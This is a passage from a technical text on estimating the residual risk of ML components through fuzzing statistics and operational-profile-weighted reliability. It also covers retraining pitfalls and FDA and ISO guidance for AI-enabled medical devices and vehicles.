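A fuzzer that has run for a day without finding a violation has shown something, but it isn't obvious what. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows an answer from ecology. Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. The estimated probability that the next input follows a new path is

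(paths that exactly one input has followed) / (inputs run).

The formula gives the share of inputs that would have revealed a new path if they had come last. An input would have done so only if no other input in the record followed the same path.

Böhme's example is libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The discovery probability was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had fallen to 8 in 10 million, and the expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to 15 minutes. Böhme counts a crashing path as a separate species, so the chance that the next input reveals a first crash is at most the discovery probability.

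If the inputs were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule of three would give a much lower limit after 12 hours, about 5 in 100 million. The discovery probability is more cautious, and it also shows whether the search is still finding new behaviour, which could lead it to a bug later.

Both figures describe the next input the fuzzer generates, not the next one a user supplies. Böhme points out that the statistics cover only the inputs the fuzzer can make by applying its alterations to its seeds. If no alteration of an implant's test pictures can turn a kitchen into a street at night, a low discovery probability is no evidence about how the implant behaves on streets at night.

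When applying the method to a neural network, a tester has to choose carefully what counts as a species. A tester who used bins of the output range would have recorded no new species for Test 6 in the implant example, although it broke two limits by more than any earlier test. Defining a separate species for each kind and size of violation would avoid this.

### The fuzzer changes as it learns

The estimate assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because each promising input it keeps as a new seed changes the distribution of later inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls the result adaptive bias and compares it to a problem in ecology. Ecologists who find a rare species may search the surrounding area more thoroughly, which makes the species look more common than it is. They correct for this by giving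 less weight to observations their method was more likely to include, much as importance sampling does.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk for greybox fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given bug rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who relies on such an estimate might stop the fuzzer when it needed to run for orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues introduced two new classes of estimator to address this bias.

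*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) examines another source of error, which is that one input can run many code blocks for the first time. In the paper's illustration, the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 10.21, above the maximum of 1 for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one such block. There are 3, so the estimate is 0.03.

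On eight real programs with a non-adaptive fuzzer, this reduced the median error to a fifth. But on four programs with bugs, it still overestimated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, because most new code contains no bug.

Estimates of the discovery probability were far off for adaptive fuzzers. One earlier estimator was typically about 2,600 times too low. Lee and Böhme's was typically about 33 times too high, with an error that ranged from a factor of 2 on one program to nearly 700 on another. Theirs is much better for safety, because an underestimate ends the search too soon, whereas an overestimate wastes testing time. But an estimate that may be hundreds of times too high is little help in judging whether a component meets a target such as one failure in a million. The programs tested were also conventional, and the errors could be different for neural networks.

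### Weighting each cell by its use

Estimating the risk to users requires the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ *u*ᵢ λᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in cell *i*, λᵢ is the share of that cell that the classifier gets wrong, and λ is the probability of misclassifying the next input. Here is an example with three cells:

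| Cell | Share of use | Unsafe share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00218 |

The classifier gets about 0.22% of its inputs wrong, and 92% of those errors come from the rarest cell. Removing every error from the common cell would reduce the total by only 4%. Giving the cells equal weight would produce an average error rate of 6.7%, about 31 times too high.

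Zhao and colleagues tried the method on artificial data (points in a square, in two classes) and on two standard collections of pictures.

| Data | Error on the test set | Unsafe share, cells weighted equally | Unsafe share, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

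Weighting made the result worse on the points because the data was densest near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes. On MNIST, weighting removed about two-thirds of the apparent errors, so the network must have failed mostly in the less common cells. "Use" here only means how common similar pictures are in the collection, because nobody was using these classifiers.

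### Where do the profile and the cells come from?

Zhao and colleagues estimate the profile by placing a small bell-shaped curve on each recorded input and adding up the curves. This works if the recorded inputs resemble those the component receives in use, but developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each class so that the model learns the rare ones too. Zhao and colleagues note that estimating the profile requires no labels, so a developer can use raw recordings or simulations instead and update the estimate once the component is running.

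Even a good recording contains few examples of rare inputs. With 1,000 recorded inputs, about 10 would fall in the rare cell above. If the unsafe shares were known exactly, the standard error of the total would still be about

0.2 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0006,

which puts the upper limit at 97.5% confidence near 0.0034, more than half as high again as the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues' published confidence limits seem to contain a mistake. For the points in a square, they give an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would make the limit about 0.0088. Adding 1.96 times the variance itself gives the published limit. Either the column labelled variance contains standard deviations, or the limit should be nearly twice as high.

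The cells are a harder problem because each must be small enough for all its inputs to have the same correct class. Zhao and colleagues base the size on the shortest distance between two differently labelled examples, which gives 62,500 cells for points in a square. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so they compress each MNIST picture to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 picture to 16, then test only the most common cells. The correct class can also change closer to an example than the nearest differently labelled example, which is a weakness of MuL2's overlap rule too.

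Most cells contain no labelled example. For these cells, Zhao and colleagues run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and take its most common answer as correct. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer on 80% of a cell, this method records an unsafe share of only 20%. They acknowledge that their assumption is strong, and suggest asking people to label cells where the classifier may be doing very badly.

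Testing only the most common cells is also risky. Zhao and colleagues suggest covering, for example, 99% of use and assuming either the worst case or an average for the rest. In the three-cell example, the first two cells cover exactly 99%. Assuming that the rare cell is like the other two gives a total of about 0.0002, a twelfth of the true figure. Assuming that the classifier gets everything in the rare cell wrong gives 0.0102, nearly five times too high. Only the worst-case assumption is safe to use, but it could make a good component fail its target.

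In the journal version, Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of regions around recorded inputs and weight the results by how often each region occurs in use. This doesn't systematically exclude rare regions, but a small sample can still miss an important one.

These objections are serious, but they apply to any claim about how often a component will fail. The model has the advantage of making a developer write the assumptions down.

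### Choosing and retraining models

Developers can also use violations to improve a model. They can add the violating inputs to the training data with correct answers, or train several versions and keep the one with the fewest violations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testing without considering the operational profile can waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or that users will almost never meet. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely in use. If the rare cell in the example accounted for one input in 10 million instead of one in 100, fixing it would hardly change the total.

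After retraining a model, the developer needs to test it from new seeds. The model may have learned to handle only the violations it was trained on and close copies of them, and rerunning the fuzzer from the same seeds would mostly produce such copies. The developer should therefore set some seeds aside before the first run, as with validation data, and use them only at the end. Testing with a second search method would also help, because retraining on images from gradient-based attacks did not fix the faults that coverage-driven tools had found.

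Choosing the version with the fewest violations creates the same problem, even without retraining. Suppose that 20 versions are equally safe and a fuzzer finds 100 violations in each on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the 20 counts will be about 81, so that version will look 19% safer than the average through luck alone. A new test of it with fresh seeds would have an expected count of 100.

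Reports should also give the validation loss with a low violation count, because a component can often stay within limits most easily by doing nothing. An implant encoder that set every amplitude to zero and kept its pulses short would break none of the four limits, but its user would see nothing. Zhao and colleagues give the similar example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture, which is perfectly robust because altering a picture cannot change its answer.

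The trade-off occurs in less extreme forms. Dong and colleagues trained a sign detector for a small wheeled robot on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Its average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects correctly, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They describe reliability as roughly the product of how well a model handles new inputs and how robust it is around them. Taken literally, this means that if the detector's robustness was already above 0.83, the training could only have made it less reliable. The same kind of training did reduce the probability of misclassification for some of their other models.

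A sensible rule would be to first set a limit on violations, then choose the model with the lowest validation loss among those that meet it. Adding violations and loss into one score would again let a good average make up for dangerous outputs.

### What regulators and standards ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including implants and diagnostic software. In January 2025 it published 67 pages of draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the guidance as covering a product's whole life, from development to use. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). The FDA's list of planned publications includes the final version, but not among its top priorities.

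The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *AI as health care* that the FDA expects developers to validate performance and safety across representative populations and to monitor the device once it is in use. Such validation is closer to sampling from an operational profile than to fuzzing, because sheared and noisy pictures don't represent any patient population. Fuzzing could supplement this validation but would not replace it.

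In August 2025, the FDA finalized separate guidance that affects retraining. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan could include a fuzzing test with fresh seeds that every retrained model must pass. FDA reviewers would have to decide whether that test was good enough.

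The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is meant to help developers argue convincingly that a vehicle's AI poses no unreasonable risk. The scope in ISO's earlier draft includes verification and validation techniques and the evidence that a safety argument needs. But the published document does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks, so developers have to justify their choice of test. The European standards body ETSI covers the security testing of AI in a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements.

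None of these bodies appears to have named a fuzzing result or a count of unsafe inputs as sufficient evidence that an ML component is safe. A developer can still use either in a safety argument if the claim matches the test. For a retrained retinal encoder, fuzzing could support the claim that a search of a stated length, from stated seeds, found no impossible pulse. To claim with 95% confidence that such pulses occur on fewer than one picture in a million, the developer would need to test about three million independent pictures like those from patients' cameras and find no impossible pulses.
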